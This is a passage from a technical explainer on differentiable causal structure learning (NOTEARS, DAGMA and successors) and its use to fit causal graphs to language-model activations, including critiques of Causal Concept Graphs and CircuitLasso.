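The first term adds up the squared prediction errors. The second adds up the sizes of the weights, so a low score requires a graph that predicts well with few arrows.

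This method has to ban cycles because otherwise every variable could be its own parent and predict itself perfectly. Banning only self-loops would help little, because two correlated variables each help to predict the other and would usually get arrows in both directions. Banning all cycles allows at most one of those two arrows.

Trying every DAG is feasible only for very small graphs. There are 25 DAGs with three nodes and 783,702,329,343 with eight, by the recursion given in *Concomitant DAG Learning* (Mateos, Rey and colleagues, 2026). A computer that scored a billion graphs a second would finish eight nodes in 13 minutes but need about 130 years for ten. Better exact methods can handle a few dozen nodes, but the problem is NP-hard, so nobody expects a method that is fast in every case. Older approximate methods therefore add, remove or reverse one arrow at a time and check for cycles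 after each change.

### Counting walks that return to their start

Zheng and colleagues replaced this search with a formula that is zero for acyclic graphs and positive for all others. Their method, NOTEARS, can then adjust all the weights at once by gradient descent, much like training a neural network.

The formula uses the powers of an adjacency matrix $A$, which add up walks, as described earlier. The diagonal of $A^k$ covers closed walks of length $k$, which end where they began. The sum of the diagonal, called the trace and written $\mathrm{tr}(A^k)$, adds up all these closed walks. If no weights are negative, the graph is acyclic exactly when this trace is zero for every $k\ge1$.

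Adding the traces for $k=1$ to $d$ would be enough, since a graph with a cycle always has one of at most $d$ arrows. But the numbers can become enormous. In a graph of 50 nodes with arrows between all pairs in both directions, $\mathrm{tr}(A^{50})$ is more than $10^{84}$. Dividing the $k$th trace by $k!$ keeps the total manageable and produces a standard function, the matrix exponential:

$$e^A=I+A+\frac{A^2}{2!}+\frac{A^3}{3!}+\cdots, \qquad \mathrm{tr}(e^A)-d=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{\mathrm{tr}(A^k)}{k!}.$$

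Subtracting $d$ removes the trace of the identity matrix $I$, which is there even if the graph has no arrows.

Since negative weights could hide a cycle, NOTEARS squares every weight first. If $W\circ W$ is the matrix of squared entries, the formula is

$$h(W)=\mathrm{tr}\big(e^{W\circ W}\big)-d.$$

For the four-node graph from earlier with the cycle $1\to2\to3\to1$ and an extra arrow $3\to4$, all with weight 1, the sum is $3/3!+3/6!+\cdots\approx0.504$. The arrow to node 4 adds nothing because no walk returns from there.

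Now take two nodes that point at each other with weight 0.5. Squaring gives

$$W\circ W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.25\\0.25&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad (W\circ W)^2=\begin{pmatrix}0.0625&0\\0&0.0625\end{pmatrix}.$$

The odd powers have zeros on the diagonal. The second power contributes $0.125/2! = 0.0625$ and the fourth about 0.0003, so $h \approx 0.063$. If we delete either arrow, every power has a zero diagonal, and $h = 0$.

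To use the formula in gradient descent, one needs to know how $h$ changes with each weight:

$$\nabla h(W)=\big(e^{W\circ W}\big)^{T}\circ 2W.$$

The gradient's entry for the arrow $i\to j$ is twice the arrow's weight, multiplied by the total strength of the walks from $j$ back to $i$. If there are no such walks, the entry is zero and the formula doesn't affect the arrow's weight. Otherwise, gradient descent shrinks the weight. In the two-node loop, both arrows have a gradient of about 0.253.

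### Fitting the graph

The task is now to minimise $F(W)$ subject to $h(W)=0$. NOTEARS uses a general technique for such problems, the augmented Lagrangian, which adds two penalties to the score:

$$L(W)=F(W)+\alpha\,h(W)+\frac{\rho}{2}\,h(W)^2.$$

The numbers $\alpha$ and $\rho$ set how much a cycle costs. The procedure raises the cost in stages:

1. Choose starting values for $W$ and $\alpha$.
2. Minimise $L$ over all the weights. If $h$ has not fallen to a set fraction of its previous value, increase $\rho$ and minimise again.
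3. Increase $\alpha$ by $\rho\,h(W)$, so that any remaining cycles cost more in the next round.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until $h$ is below a small tolerance, such as $10^{-8}$.
5. Set every weight smaller than a threshold to zero. Zheng and colleagues used 0.3.

Steps 2 and 3 usually took fewer than ten rounds. Computing $h$ takes time proportional to $d^3$, so doubling the number of nodes makes each calculation take about eight times as long.

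The thresholding in step 5 removes the faint arrows that keep the numerical solution from being exactly acyclic, but it also determines which weak effects count as arrows. In the simulations of Zheng and colleagues, every true weight was between 0.5 and 2 in size, so a threshold of 0.3 fell in the gap between zero and the smallest true weights. Real data may not have such a gap. Zheng and colleagues call their fixed threshold suboptimal and suggest future work on choosing it from the data.

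The 2018 NOTEARS experiments used random graphs with 10 to 100 nodes, 20 or 1,000 observations, and three types of noise. The strongest competitor was a fast version of greedy equivalence search, one of the older methods that change one arrow at a time. It did well on sparse graphs but got worse as the number of arrows per node grew, and NOTEARS was clearly better on denser graphs.

For ten-node graphs, the researchers compared NOTEARS with the best possible DAG, which they found by exact search. The scores, which combine fit and sparsity (lower is better), were often close. In one setting with dense graphs and 1,000 observations, the best possible score was 18.29. NOTEARS reached 18.69 before thresholding, the final clean-up step, which raised the score to 29.91.

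The results were less encouraging in the one test on real data, which used measurements of 11 proteins and other molecules in 7,466 human immune cells. Biologists have an agreed network of 20 arrows for these molecules. The standard error measure, structural Hamming distance (SHD), counts the arrows one must add, delete or reverse to get the correct graph. NOTEARS and the greedy method both had an SHD of 22, which is worse than the 20 that a graph with no arrows would have scored.

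### DAGMA replaces the exponential with a determinant

NOTEARS gives long cycles very little weight because it divides the contribution of cycles of length $k$ by $k!$. Bello, Aragam and Ravikumar (2022), in *DAGMA*, consider a single cycle through all $d$ nodes with every weight equal to 1 or −1. With 13 nodes, $h$ is about $2\times10^{-9}$, which is below NOTEARS's stopping tolerance, so the program would treat this strong cycle as absent. Mateos and colleagues note that least-squares methods such as NOTEARS tend to leave long false cycles in their graphs.

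DAGMA uses a different property of DAGs. List the nodes in an order in which every arrow points forward. The matrix $sI-W\circ W$, where $s$ is a positive number, then has $s$ everywhere on its diagonal and zeros below it. The determinant of such a matrix is the product of its diagonal, $s^d$. Reordering the nodes does not change the determinant, so every DAG satisfies

$$\det(sI-W\circ W)=s^d.$$

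Taking logarithms gives the DAGMA formula:

$$h_s(W)=d\log s-\log\det(sI-W\circ W).$$

The converse holds only under a restriction. Two nodes with no arrows between them, but each with a self-loop of squared weight 2, give $(1-2)(1-2)=1$ at $s=1$, the same value as an acyclic graph. Bello and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring the spectral radius of $W\circ W$, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, to be less than $s$. Inside this domain, $h_s$ is zero for DAGs and positive for every other graph. The domain includes all DAGs for any $s>0$, because their eigenvalues are all zero.

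For the two-node loop with weights of 0.5, the spectral radius is 0.25, so $s=1$ is allowed. The determinant is $1-0.25\times0.25=0.9375$, so $h_1=-\log(0.9375)\approx0.065$. If either arrow is removed, the determinant is 1 and $h_1=0$.

The two formulas nearly agree here because both count closed walks. Nazaret, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Differentiable Causal Discovery*, place them in one family, which differs only in the weight given to each length of walk. At $s=1$,

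$$h_1(W)=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{\mathrm{tr}\big((W\circ W)^k\big)}{k}.$$

A cycle with $k$ nodes appears $k$ times in the trace, once for each starting node. Dividing by $k$ counts the cycle once, whatever its length. Dividing by $k!$ instead gives it a weight of $1/(k-1)!$, which is 1 for a cycle of two nodes and about 1 in 479 million for one of 13.

DAGMA still has difficulty with long cycles of weak arrows, because it multiplies the squared weights along the cycle. If the 13 arrows have weight 0.5 instead of 1, the product is $0.25^{13}$, or about $1.5\times10^{-8}$, and $h_1$ is about the same. Reducing $s$ to 0.3 raises $h_s$ to about 0.1, because each squared weight is divided by $s$. Similarly, Bello and colleagues suggest lowering $s$ slightly as the fit progresses to get larger gradients near a DAG. But a smaller $s$ also shrinks the domain, so one large step can take the weights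 outside it.

Nazaret and colleagues prove that every formula in this family has such problems once there are more than two nodes. For some graphs, scaling all the weights down makes the value vanish extremely fast, and for others, scaling them up makes it explode. They use the spectral radius itself as the penalty instead, an idea from Lee and colleagues (2019). It depends on the strength of a cycle but hardly on its length:

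| Graph | NOTEARS | DAGMA | Spectral radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-node loop, weights 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.065 ($s=1$) | 0.25 |
| The same with one arrow deleted | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 13-node cycle, weights 1 | $2\times10^{-9}$ | 4.35 ($s=1.001$) | 1 |
| 13-node cycle, weights 0.5 | $3\times10^{-17}$ | $1.5\times10^{-8}$ ($s=1$) | 0.25 |

Their method first removes unpromising arrows without regard to cycles, then adds the penalty. They report that it handles thousands of variables, whereas earlier methods did poorly beyond tens of variables. However, Bello and colleagues fit linear models with 1,000 nodes, so the number of variables at which problems begin evidently depends on the data.

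DAGMA also simplifies the fitting by minimising $\mu F(W)+h_s(W)$ several times, each time with a smaller $\mu$, for example 1, 0.1 and 0.01. As $\mu$ shrinks, avoiding cycles matters more relative to fitting the data. The procedure starts with no arrows, which is inside the domain. Bello and colleagues prove that the result is a DAG in the limit as $\mu$ approaches zero. In practice, users stop before reaching that limit and still apply a threshold.

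In the DAGMA paper's simulations with linear models, DAGMA was faster than NOTEARS and made fewer errors. With small neural networks instead of linear models, DAGMA was still faster, but the two were about equally accurate.

### A gradient that vanishes at every DAG

NOTEARS and DAGMA both square the weights, which weakens their push to remove small ones. Suppose $1\to2$ has weight 0.5 and $2\to1$ has a small weight $b$. Both formulas are then approximately $0.25b^2$. Their slope with respect to $b$ is approximately $0.5b$, so the push to remove $2\to1$ shrinks to zero as $b$ does.

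But a larger $b$ may fit the data better. Say the score $F$ improves by 0.1 for each unit increase in $b$, and we multiply the penalty by $\alpha$. The improvement from a small increase in $b$ equals the added penalty when $0.5\alpha b=0.1$, which gives $b=0.2/\alpha$. Even with $\alpha=1{,}000$, the second arrow keeps a weight of 0.0002. No finite $\alpha$ removes the arrow completely, so the user has to apply a threshold.

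*DAGs with No Fears* proves that this happens in general. At the solution of a well-behaved constrained problem, the pull of the score and the push of the constraint cancel:

$$\nabla F(W)+\lambda\nabla h(W)=0.$$

(Here $\lambda$ weights the constraint, not the sparsity penalty.) But $\nabla h$ is zero at every DAG, so the equation can only hold if $\nabla F$ is zero too. For a convex score such as squared error, this would mean that the best unconstrained fit is already acyclic. In all other cases, the NOTEARS procedure approaches a DAG without reaching one, even with $\rho$ around $10^{16}$.

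Bello and colleagues point out an advantage of the same property. The gradient of their formula is zero only at DAGs, so minimizing the formula on its own never gets stuck at a graph with cycles. The formula also gives no reason to prefer one DAG to another. In a two-node loop, following its gradient in small steps reduces both squared weights by equal amounts until one reaches zero. Weights of 0.5 and 0.4 become 0.3 and 0, so the stronger arrow remains whether or not it points from cause to effect.

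*DAGs with No Fears* proposes using absolute values instead of squares. The penalty in the example is then about $0.5b$, which has a constant slope, and every locally best DAG satisfies a rewritten form of the balance equation. This change alone did not give the most accurate graphs, but adding a local search after the fit helped. The search removes arrows that lie on cycles, restores arrows that no longer need to be excluded, and tries reversing others. It typically cut the SHD of other methods' graphs by at least half.

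If all the true weights are positive, the formula doesn't need squares or absolute values. *Exploiting Non-Negativity in DAG Structure Learning* (Rey, Navarro and colleagues, 2026) allows only weights of zero or more and uses $d\log s-\log\det(sI-W)$. In the example, at $s=1$, the slope with respect to $b$ is about 0.5 when $b$ is near zero. Once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.2, the penalty outweighs the pull from the data and pushes $b$ to exactly zero.

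On simulated graphs with 100 nodes, 1,000 observations and only positive weights, their method averaged an SHD of 0.01, compared with 22 for DAGMA and 48 for NOTEARS. Part of the advantage comes from knowing that the weights are positive, since DAGMA averaged 3.75 when restricted to positive weights. But the graphs of many systems need negative weights. For example, features in a language model often suppress one another.

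*Smooth, Sparse, and Stable* (Wu and Li, 2026) keeps both signs by mixing squares with absolute values. An absolute value has a sharp corner at zero, which gradient methods handle badly, so the method rounds it off slightly. The rounding flattens the slope at zero again, but a separate step for the sparsity penalty sets small weights to exactly zero. Wu and Li prove that the method finds the right arrows in a finite number of steps, assuming, among other things, that true and false arrows differ enough in their effects on the data. They acknowledge that this assumption can fail when variables are highly correlated.

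Another 2026 formula solves a different problem. Yang, Domeniconi and colleagues (2026), in *Coarse-to-Fine Learning of Dynamic Causal Structures*, learn graphs that change over time, and found that DAGMA's weights could leave the domain during training, which meant starting again with smaller steps. They divide $W\circ W$ by its largest column sum before taking the determinant:

$$h_{\mathrm{norm}}(W)=d\log s-\log\det\!\left(sI-\frac{W\circ W}{\|W\circ W\|_1}\right), \qquad s=1.001.$$

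The spectral radius of the scaled matrix is at most 1, so the formula always stays inside its domain. Weakening every arrow equally also no longer makes a cycle harder to detect. But the gradient still vanishes at every DAG, by the paper's theorem. For example, with weights of 0.5 and $b$, the normalised formula is close to $4b^2$ for small $b$, so its slope is also zero at $b = 0$.

### Using an order instead of a penalty

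A graph is acyclic exactly when we can order its nodes so that every arrow points forward. If we already know such an order, we don't need a formula to prevent cycles. For each node, we use an ordinary regression to predict its value from the nodes before it, and draw arrows from the ones that help. Every arrow then points forward, so the graph can't contain a cycle.

When the order is unknown, the method has to search for it. Any DAG can be written as

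$$W=\Pi^{T}U\,\Pi,$$

where $\Pi$ is a permutation matrix, which puts the nodes in order, and $U$ has nonzero entries only above its diagonal. Mateos and colleagues describe several methods that adjust $\Pi$ and $U$ together, and one that repeatedly swaps nodes in the order and refits the weights. Every candidate is an exact DAG, so no threshold is needed to remove cycles. But 50 nodes have about $3\times10^{64}$ orders, and a mistake near the start of the line can affect many arrows. Finding the right order is still difficult, especially with little data.

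ALIAS, which Duong and colleagues introduced in 2024, orders the nodes by giving each one a numerical score, and allows an arrow only from a lower score to a higher one. This rules out cycles, because the score would have to rise with every arrow and yet return to its starting value. The method uses reinforcement learning to search for scores and arrows that fit the data well.

ENCO (Lippe et al., 2021) instead learns two numbers for each pair of variables, one for whether an arrow exists and another for which way it points. The probabilities of the two directions add up to one, so they can't both be high, but longer cycles remain possible during training. ENCO learns the directions from interventions, and the proof that it finds the true acyclic graph assumes interventions on every variable. This is far more information than NOTEARS or DAGMA gets, so comparing their accuracy directly is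 unfair.

A neural network's layers partly order its features, so a researcher who fits a graph to activations from several layers could forbid arrows from later layers to earlier ones. The architecture doesn't determine the direction of arrows between features in the same layer.

### How a change of units can reverse an arrow

All these methods can return a DAG whose arrows point the wrong way. The simplest case has two variables. Suppose $X$ causes $Y$ by the rules

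$$X:=z_1, \qquad Y:=X+z_2,$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. Then $X$ has variance 1 and $Y$ has variance 2.

Least squares scores each of the two possible arrows by the total variance it leaves unexplained. With $X\to Y$, nothing predicts $X$, so its full variance of 1 is unexplained, and $X$ predicts $Y$ with an error of variance 1. The total is 2. With $Y\to X$, nothing predicts $Y$, so its full variance of 2 is unexplained, and the best prediction of $X$ is $0.5Y$, with an error of variance 0.5. The total is 2.5, so least squares correctly selects $X\to Y$.

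Now record $X$ in units a third as large, so that every value of $X$ is three times what it was. The causal relation is the same, but the answer changes:

| Scale of the data | Total for $X\to Y$ | Total for $Y\to X$ | Chosen arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 2 | 2.5 | $X\to Y$ |
| Both variables rescaled to variance 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | tie |
| $X$ multiplied by 3 | 10 | 6.5 | $Y\to X$ |

The difference between the totals is always $r^2(\mathrm{Var}\,X-\mathrm{Var}\,Y)$, where $r$ is the correlation. Ignoring the sparsity penalty, least squares therefore draws the arrow between any two correlated variables from the one with the smaller variance to the one with the larger, whatever caused the correlation.

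This rule is usually right on typical simulated data, because each variable adds its own noise to what it receives from its parents, and variance tends to build up along the arrows. In a chain with noise of variance 1 and weights drawn as in the 2018 experiments, the average variances of the first four nodes are about 1, 2.8, 5.8 and 11.2.

In *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) showed that the remarkable accuracy of some continuous methods on commonly used simulations was explained by high varsortability, their score for how well the order of increasing variance agrees with the causal order. A simple baseline did equally well by sorting the variables by variance and regressing each one on those before it. When the researchers standardised the data, giving every variable the same variance, the continuous methods failed to recover the true DAG or even a graph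 that implies the same statistical independences.

Reisach and colleagues found that the usual way of generating simulated data also leaves a pattern in the covariances, which a method could exploit even after the data are standardised. Good results on standardised simulations may therefore not carry over to real data.

Sorting by variance doesn't explain every recent result. In the comparison by Rey and colleagues, the sorting baseline found 96% of the true arrows, as many as DAGMA. But 15% of the arrows it reported were wrong, compared with 3% for DAGMA and almost none for their own method. Those data had equal noise variances, though, and in that case the scale does contain information about direction.

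Rescaling all variables by the same factor can also affect the learned graph. Mateos and colleagues report tests on 200-node graphs in which they raised the common noise variance from 1 to 5. In a linear model, this is equivalent to multiplying every variable by about 2.2. DAGMA's SHD rose from 100 to 194 because the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ no longer suited the noise level. The SHD of CoLiDE, which estimates the noise level along with the graph, rose only from 87 to 106.

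CoLiDE can also estimate a separate noise level for each variable, which avoids the assumption that they are all equal. But for linear models with Gaussian noise, that assumption was what determined the direction of the arrow between $X$ and $Y$. Without it, even unlimited data can't settle the question. The rules

$$Y:=u_1, \qquad X:=0.5Y+u_2,$$

with Gaussian noise of variance 2 for $u_1$ and 0.5 for $u_2$, produce exactly the same distribution of $X$ and $Y$ as the original ones.

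### When observational data can determine direction

Graphs that imply the same statistical independences form a Markov equivalence class. For three variables, $X\to Y\to Z$, $X\leftarrow Y\leftarrow Z$ and $X\leftarrow Y\to Z$ all belong to one class. In each of them, $X$ and $Z$ are related but become independent once we know $Y$. The graph $X\to Y\leftarrow Z$ is different, because there $X$ and $Z$ start out independent and become related once we know $Y$. Some arrows therefore have a direction that observational data can reveal, and others need further assumptions. Mateos and colleagues survey what is known:

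| Assumed model | What unlimited observational data determine |
|---|---|
| Linear, Gaussian noise with unknown and unequal variances | the Markov equivalence class |
| Linear, noise variances equal or known up to a common factor | the whole DAG |
| Linear, non-Gaussian noise | the whole DAG |
| Smooth nonlinear functions plus Gaussian noise | the whole DAG |

The result for the equivalence class also assumes faithfulness, meaning that variables are independent only when the graph requires it. Exact cancellation, as in the earlier four-node example, violates this assumption.

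Non-Gaussian noise helps identify the direction of an edge because a model with the wrong direction has errors that depend on its input. Let $X$ and $z_2$ be independent and uniform between −1 and 1, with $Y=X+z_2$ as before. If $Y$ is 2, then $X$ must be 1, but if $Y$ is 0, then $X$ could be anything from −1 to 1. The size of the errors in a model with $Y\to X$ therefore depends on $Y$, so the errors aren't independent noise. Least squares measures only the total size of the errors, so a method needs a different score to use this dependence.

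These results concern what the data determine and don't show that a particular program will find it. Rey and colleagues prove more than most for their version with positive weights. With unlimited data and noise variances that are equal or known up to a common factor, the true DAG is the unique best solution of their penalised problem if the penalty is strong enough. Their fitting steps converge to it if they start close enough, but nothing guarantees such a start, although the method did very well in simulations.

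*Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (Deng, Lee and Aragam, 2026) gives guarantees for limited data. Its theorem covers yes-or-no variables, counts and Gaussian variables, and holds for any exact acyclicity formula, including those of NOTEARS and DAGMA. With high probability, the graph with the best penalised score orders the variables in a way that fits one of the sparsest DAGs that could produce the observed distribution. Its estimated weights are also close to those of such a DAG.

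The theorem requires the number of observations to grow roughly with the fourth power of the number of variables, so doubling the variables requires about 16 times as much data. It also requires that no true weight be too close to zero. It applies only to the best-scoring graph, which gradient descent may fail to find. And the sparsest DAG need not be the true one, since DAGs with different numbers of arrows can produce the same distribution.

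The standard guarantees also assume that the records include every common cause of two or more variables, which Bello and colleagues admit is rarely true in practice. In the earlier refusal example, one activation drives both a later activation and the refusal. If the records left out the first activation, NOTEARS or DAGMA would draw an arrow between the later activation and the refusal, and either direction would be wrong.

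## Learning a graph from recorded activations

NOTEARS and its successors need only a table of numbers, which a language model can produce with little compute. A researcher runs the model on a few hundred prompts, records how active each feature is, and fits a graph to the records without intervening on the model. Two methods from 2026 do this with a linear structural model. Causal Concept Graphs penalizes cycles, while CircuitLasso avoids them by taking the order of the nodes from the model's layers.

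### Causal Concept Graphs

Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, wanted to find out which features interact during multi-step reasoning, and in what order. They used GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and 355 million parameters, and 300 questions from each of three datasets: ARC-Challenge (school science), StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that depend on unstated facts) and LogiQA (logical deduction). They built a separate graph for each dataset:

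1. Run GPT-2 Medium on each question and average the residual stream at layer 12 over all the tokens. This gives one vector of 1,024 numbers per question.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder with 256 features on these vectors. On each question it keeps the 13 strongest features and sets the rest to zero.
3. Take the 64 features that are active most often, and put their activations in a table $C$ with one row per question.
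4. Find the adjacency matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\|C-CW\|_F^2+\lambda_1\|W\|_1+\lambda_2\,h(W), \qquad h(W)=\mathrm{tr}\big(e^{W\circ W}\big)-64.$$

The paper calls $h$ the DAGMA penalty, but its formula is the one from NOTEARS, whereas DAGMA uses a determinant. The graphs had 226 arrows for ARC-Challenge, 260 for StrategyQA and 234 for LogiQA, each about 6% of the entries in $W$.

These graphs may not be acyclic. NOTEARS increases the penalty on cycles until $h$ is below a tolerance such as $10^{-8}$. Meherab and colleagues instead kept the penalty's weight, $\lambda_2$, fixed at 0.05, and $h$ ended between 0.0005 and 0.0006, which they treat as zero. But a loop of two arrows with weights of 0.15 also gives $h\approx0.0005$, and both arrows would count, because their threshold for an arrow is a weight of 0.01.

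There is also little data. Each question has 13 active features, so the 64 selected features can each be active on at most 61 of the 300 questions on average. Meherab and colleagues say the chain-like shape of the LogiQA graph is consistent with sequential deduction, but the LogiQA prompts gave GPT-2 almost no words to deduce anything from, because that dataset stores its passages in a separate field.

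### Arrows within one layer

None of these arrows can exist in GPT-2 Medium, because the autoencoder reads all 64 features from the same layer, layer 12. If we change one feature, layers 13 to 24 can respond, but the model has already finished computing layer 12. This is still true after averaging over tokens, because attention carries information between tokens only on the way to a later layer. If the directions of several features overlap, one edit to the layer-12 vector could change all their readings, but that wouldn't mean one feature had influenced another.

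The correlations must therefore have another source, most obviously shared causes in earlier layers. A question about photosynthesis might activate both a plant feature and a sunlight feature because earlier layers processed the same words. Those words aren't among the 64 nodes, so the fitted graph may include an arrow between plants and sunlight. This is the omitted common cause problem again, and here it applies to every pair of nodes.

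The autoencoder can also create dependencies that GPT-2 doesn't have. It always keeps exactly 13 features, so whenever one enters the top 13, another has to drop out.

The graph may still be a useful summary of which features occur together. But it can't show the order of a model's reasoning steps, because all its nodes come from one moment in the computation.

### What the Causal Fidelity Score measures

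To test their graphs, Meherab and colleagues set one feature's column in $C$ to zero, recomputed $CW$, and measured how much the predictions for other features changed. GPT-2 takes no part in this. Let $D_i$ be the set of features that feature $i$ points to with a weight above 0.01. The effect $\Delta_i$ is the average change over $D_i$, and because $CW$ is just a weighted sum, it simplifies to

$$\Delta_i=\Big(\sum_n C_{ni}\Big)\cdot\frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{j\in D_i}W_{ij}.$$

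$\Delta_i$ is the feature's total activation multiplied by the average weight of its outgoing arrows. If the activations add up to 50 and the feature has two arrows, with weights 0.1 and 0.3, then $\Delta_i=10$. It would still be 10 if both arrows were wrong.

The Causal Fidelity Score compares 20 features that have many outgoing arrows with 20 random ones:

$$\mathrm{CFS}=\frac{1}{20}\sum_{s=1}^{20}\min\!\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{chosen}}}{\max(\Delta_{\text{random}},\,0.001)},\;10\right).$$

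Choosing features by their arrows gave an average score of 5.65, compared with 3.38 for choosing by variance, 2.48 for choosing by activation size, and 1.03 for choosing at random. Meherab and colleagues conclude that the graph picks out features with more causal influence. But the graph-based method picks features with many outgoing arrows, and the score measures effects along those same arrows. This puts the other methods, which ignore the arrows, at a disadvantage even if the graph is wrong.

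The cap of 10 makes the score still harder to interpret. When a random feature has no outgoing arrows, its $\Delta$ is 0, so the ratio is set to 10. Meherab and colleagues report that this happened often, and they therefore regard the score as a lower bound. But if 52% of the random features had no outgoing arrows, and the chosen features were no stronger than the remaining 48%, the score would be $0.52\times10+0.48\times1=5.68$, almost exactly the published result.

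I can't reconcile the random baseline, which is 1.03 on all three datasets, with about half of all features having no outgoing arrows. In that case, a quarter of random pairs would have a first feature with outgoing arrows and a second without. Those pairs alone would raise the baseline to 2.5.

Without the acyclicity penalty, the score fell from 5.65 to 4.2. This drop gives no reason to think that an acyclic graph describes GPT-2 better, although Meherab and colleagues take it as a sign that the penalty helps to recover a plausible causal order. Each version of the graph is scored on its own weights, and a penalty on cycles removes arrows. When a feature loses its last outgoing arrow, more ratios reach the cap. In the calculation above, a rise from 36% to 52% in the share of features without outgoing arrows would account for the whole difference.

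### Testing correlated components on the model itself

Correlations can still suggest good candidates if someone then intervenes on the real model to test them. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) links features in adjacent layers of Gemma 2 2B when their activations across a prompt have a correlation above 0.9. It then drops features that are active in many unrelated texts, splits the resulting graph into connected groups, and looks for groups that represent a country, a word or a relation such as "capital of".

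They then changed these groups inside Gemma. On a prompt about China's language, they switched off the China group and amplified the Nigeria group, and the model answered "English". Such swaps worked 96% of the time for facts about countries and 75% for translations, but only 48% for tasks such as putting a verb into the past tense. The experiments suggest that Gemma uses these groups as units, but they don't test individual arrows, because each intervention changed a whole group.

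A strong statistical signal can also fail an intervention test. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) clustered attention heads that tend to be active together, then disabled each cluster and compared the damage with that from disabling matched random heads. The clusters passed this test in two ordinary models with about a billion parameters each. In OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, the clustering was 3.05 standard deviations above chance, but disabling the clustered heads improved the model's predictions.

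Causal Concept Graphs could be tested similarly by removing a feature from GPT-2's residual stream at layer 12 and checking whether this changes later layers and the final answer more than removing a random feature does.

### CircuitLasso uses the order of the layers

Yin and colleagues record activations at several locations in a model and arrange them in the order in which the model computes them. If $H$ has one row per component and one column per prompt, their method, CircuitLasso, solves

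$$\hat A=\arg\min_A\;\|H-A^{T}H\|_F^2+\lambda\|A\|_1, \qquad A_{[i,j]}=0\ \text{ whenever } i\ge j.$$

Here $A_{[i,j]}$ is the block of weights from the components at location $i$ to those at location $j$. With three locations, the matrix looks like this:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&A_{[1,2]}&A_{[1,3]}\\0&0&A_{[2,3]}\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The zeros stay fixed throughout the fit. Any matrix with this pattern gives an acyclic graph, so the method needs no penalty for cycles. The task also splits into ordinary regressions that predict location 2 from location 1, then location 3 from locations 1 and 2, and so on. With the sparsity penalty $\lambda\|A\|_1$, each regression is a lasso. The problem is convex, so unlike NOTEARS, the search can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

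The blocks on the diagonal are zero too, which rules out arrows within a location. All the nodes in a Causal Concept Graph come from one location, so CircuitLasso would find no arrows between them.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on 16 of the small InterpBench transformers with known circuits, plus the benchmark's version of the name task. They ran each model on ordinary and corrupted prompts but made no interventions inside it. They again measured error by structural Hamming distance (SHD).

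| Method | Mean SHD, 17 tasks | Mean runtime | Share of true arrows found, 16 tasks | Share of reported arrows that are correct, 16 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 s | 30% | 51% |
| EAP-IG | 2.98 | 49.1 s | 49% | 85% |
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 s | 40% | 71% |
| CircuitLasso, nonlinear version | 2.84 | about 60 s | – | – |

CircuitLasso took a third of the time EAP-IG did and made the same number of errors on 11 of the 16 synthetic tasks. Yin and colleagues describe this as comparable accuracy, which seems fair for the error counts. But CircuitLasso found no correct arrows in four of the 16 tasks, compared with one for EAP-IG.

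Both methods' scores are also less impressive when compared with a graph that has no arrows. Such a graph would have an average SHD of 3.31, because the 16 circuits have 3.31 arrows on average. CircuitLasso averaged 2.35 on these tasks and EAP-IG averaged 2.19.

The name task is the only one of the 17 based on a circuit from a real language model. The overall averages and the results for the other 16 tasks imply that CircuitLasso made about 16 errors on it, EAP-IG 16 and plain EAP 12. Plain EAP therefore seems to have done best on the most realistic task, despite having the worst average.

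CircuitLasso saves the most time over EAP-IG when the prompts are long and there are few locations to study. It needs one forward pass per prompt and no backward passes, but the time its regressions take grows with the square of the number of locations. EAP-IG's running time depends mainly on the size of the model and the length of the prompts.

### Tracing features through GPT-2 small

The savings matter most for sparse-autoencoder features because there are so many of them. Yin and colleagues used autoencoders with 32,768 features for each layer of GPT-2 small, which allows more than a billion arrows between two consecutive layers. They ran GPT-2 on 8,551 sentences that linguists had labeled as grammatical or not. They then used each layer's features to predict the next layer's, and the last layer's features to predict the linguists' labels. The arrows to the labels show which features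 predict the linguists' judgments, but GPT-2 may not use those features to choose its next word.

One path follows a feature for words ending in "-self". In "He said that himself was hungry", its activation at "himself" was 1.35 and fell to zero when the researchers replaced the word with "him". They traced this feature from layer 12 back through similar features in each layer down to layer 8. The layer-11 feature responded only to "himself", while its parent in layer 10 also responded to other "-self" words.

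Other arrows are less convincing, such as the one from a feature for hunger and thirst in layer 11 to the "-self" feature in layer 12. Yin and colleagues consider it spurious, probably because the two concepts often occur in the same sentences. One could test this directly by suppressing the hunger feature in GPT-2 and checking whether the "-self" feature changes.

They also describe an arrow from a food feature in layer 8 to a hunger feature in layer 9 as anti-causal, because people are usually hungry before they eat. But that objection applies to a graph of the world. GPT-2 could well use a mention of food to infer that a sentence is about hunger, in which case the arrow would be correct for a graph of the network.

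Yin and colleagues tested the nodes by removing features from GPT-2 itself. Their circuits performed about as well as those from SHIFT, an older method that finds features by intervening on the model. But they tested the arrows only by deleting weights from the fitted linear model, a test that has the same weakness as the Causal Fidelity Score.

A more practical experiment used biographies in which gender was misleadingly correlated with profession. The researchers ranked the features in one layer of Gemma 2 9B by how well they predicted profession, removed those that a person judged to be about gender, and retrained the classifier. On test data without the correlation, the retrained classifier was 96.9% accurate, compared with 70.8% for the original classifier and 96.0% for SHIFT with retraining. CircuitLasso took 125 seconds and SHIFT took 1,056. This is a fast way to select features, but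 the experiment used only one layer, so it provides no evidence about arrows between them.

Yin and colleagues make modest claims for their graphs. They call the linear model a surrogate for the network and use its weights to rank dependencies, without interpreting them as causal effects. They also acknowledge that their graphs leave out some contributions carried by the residual stream.

### Penalising cycles when the order is known

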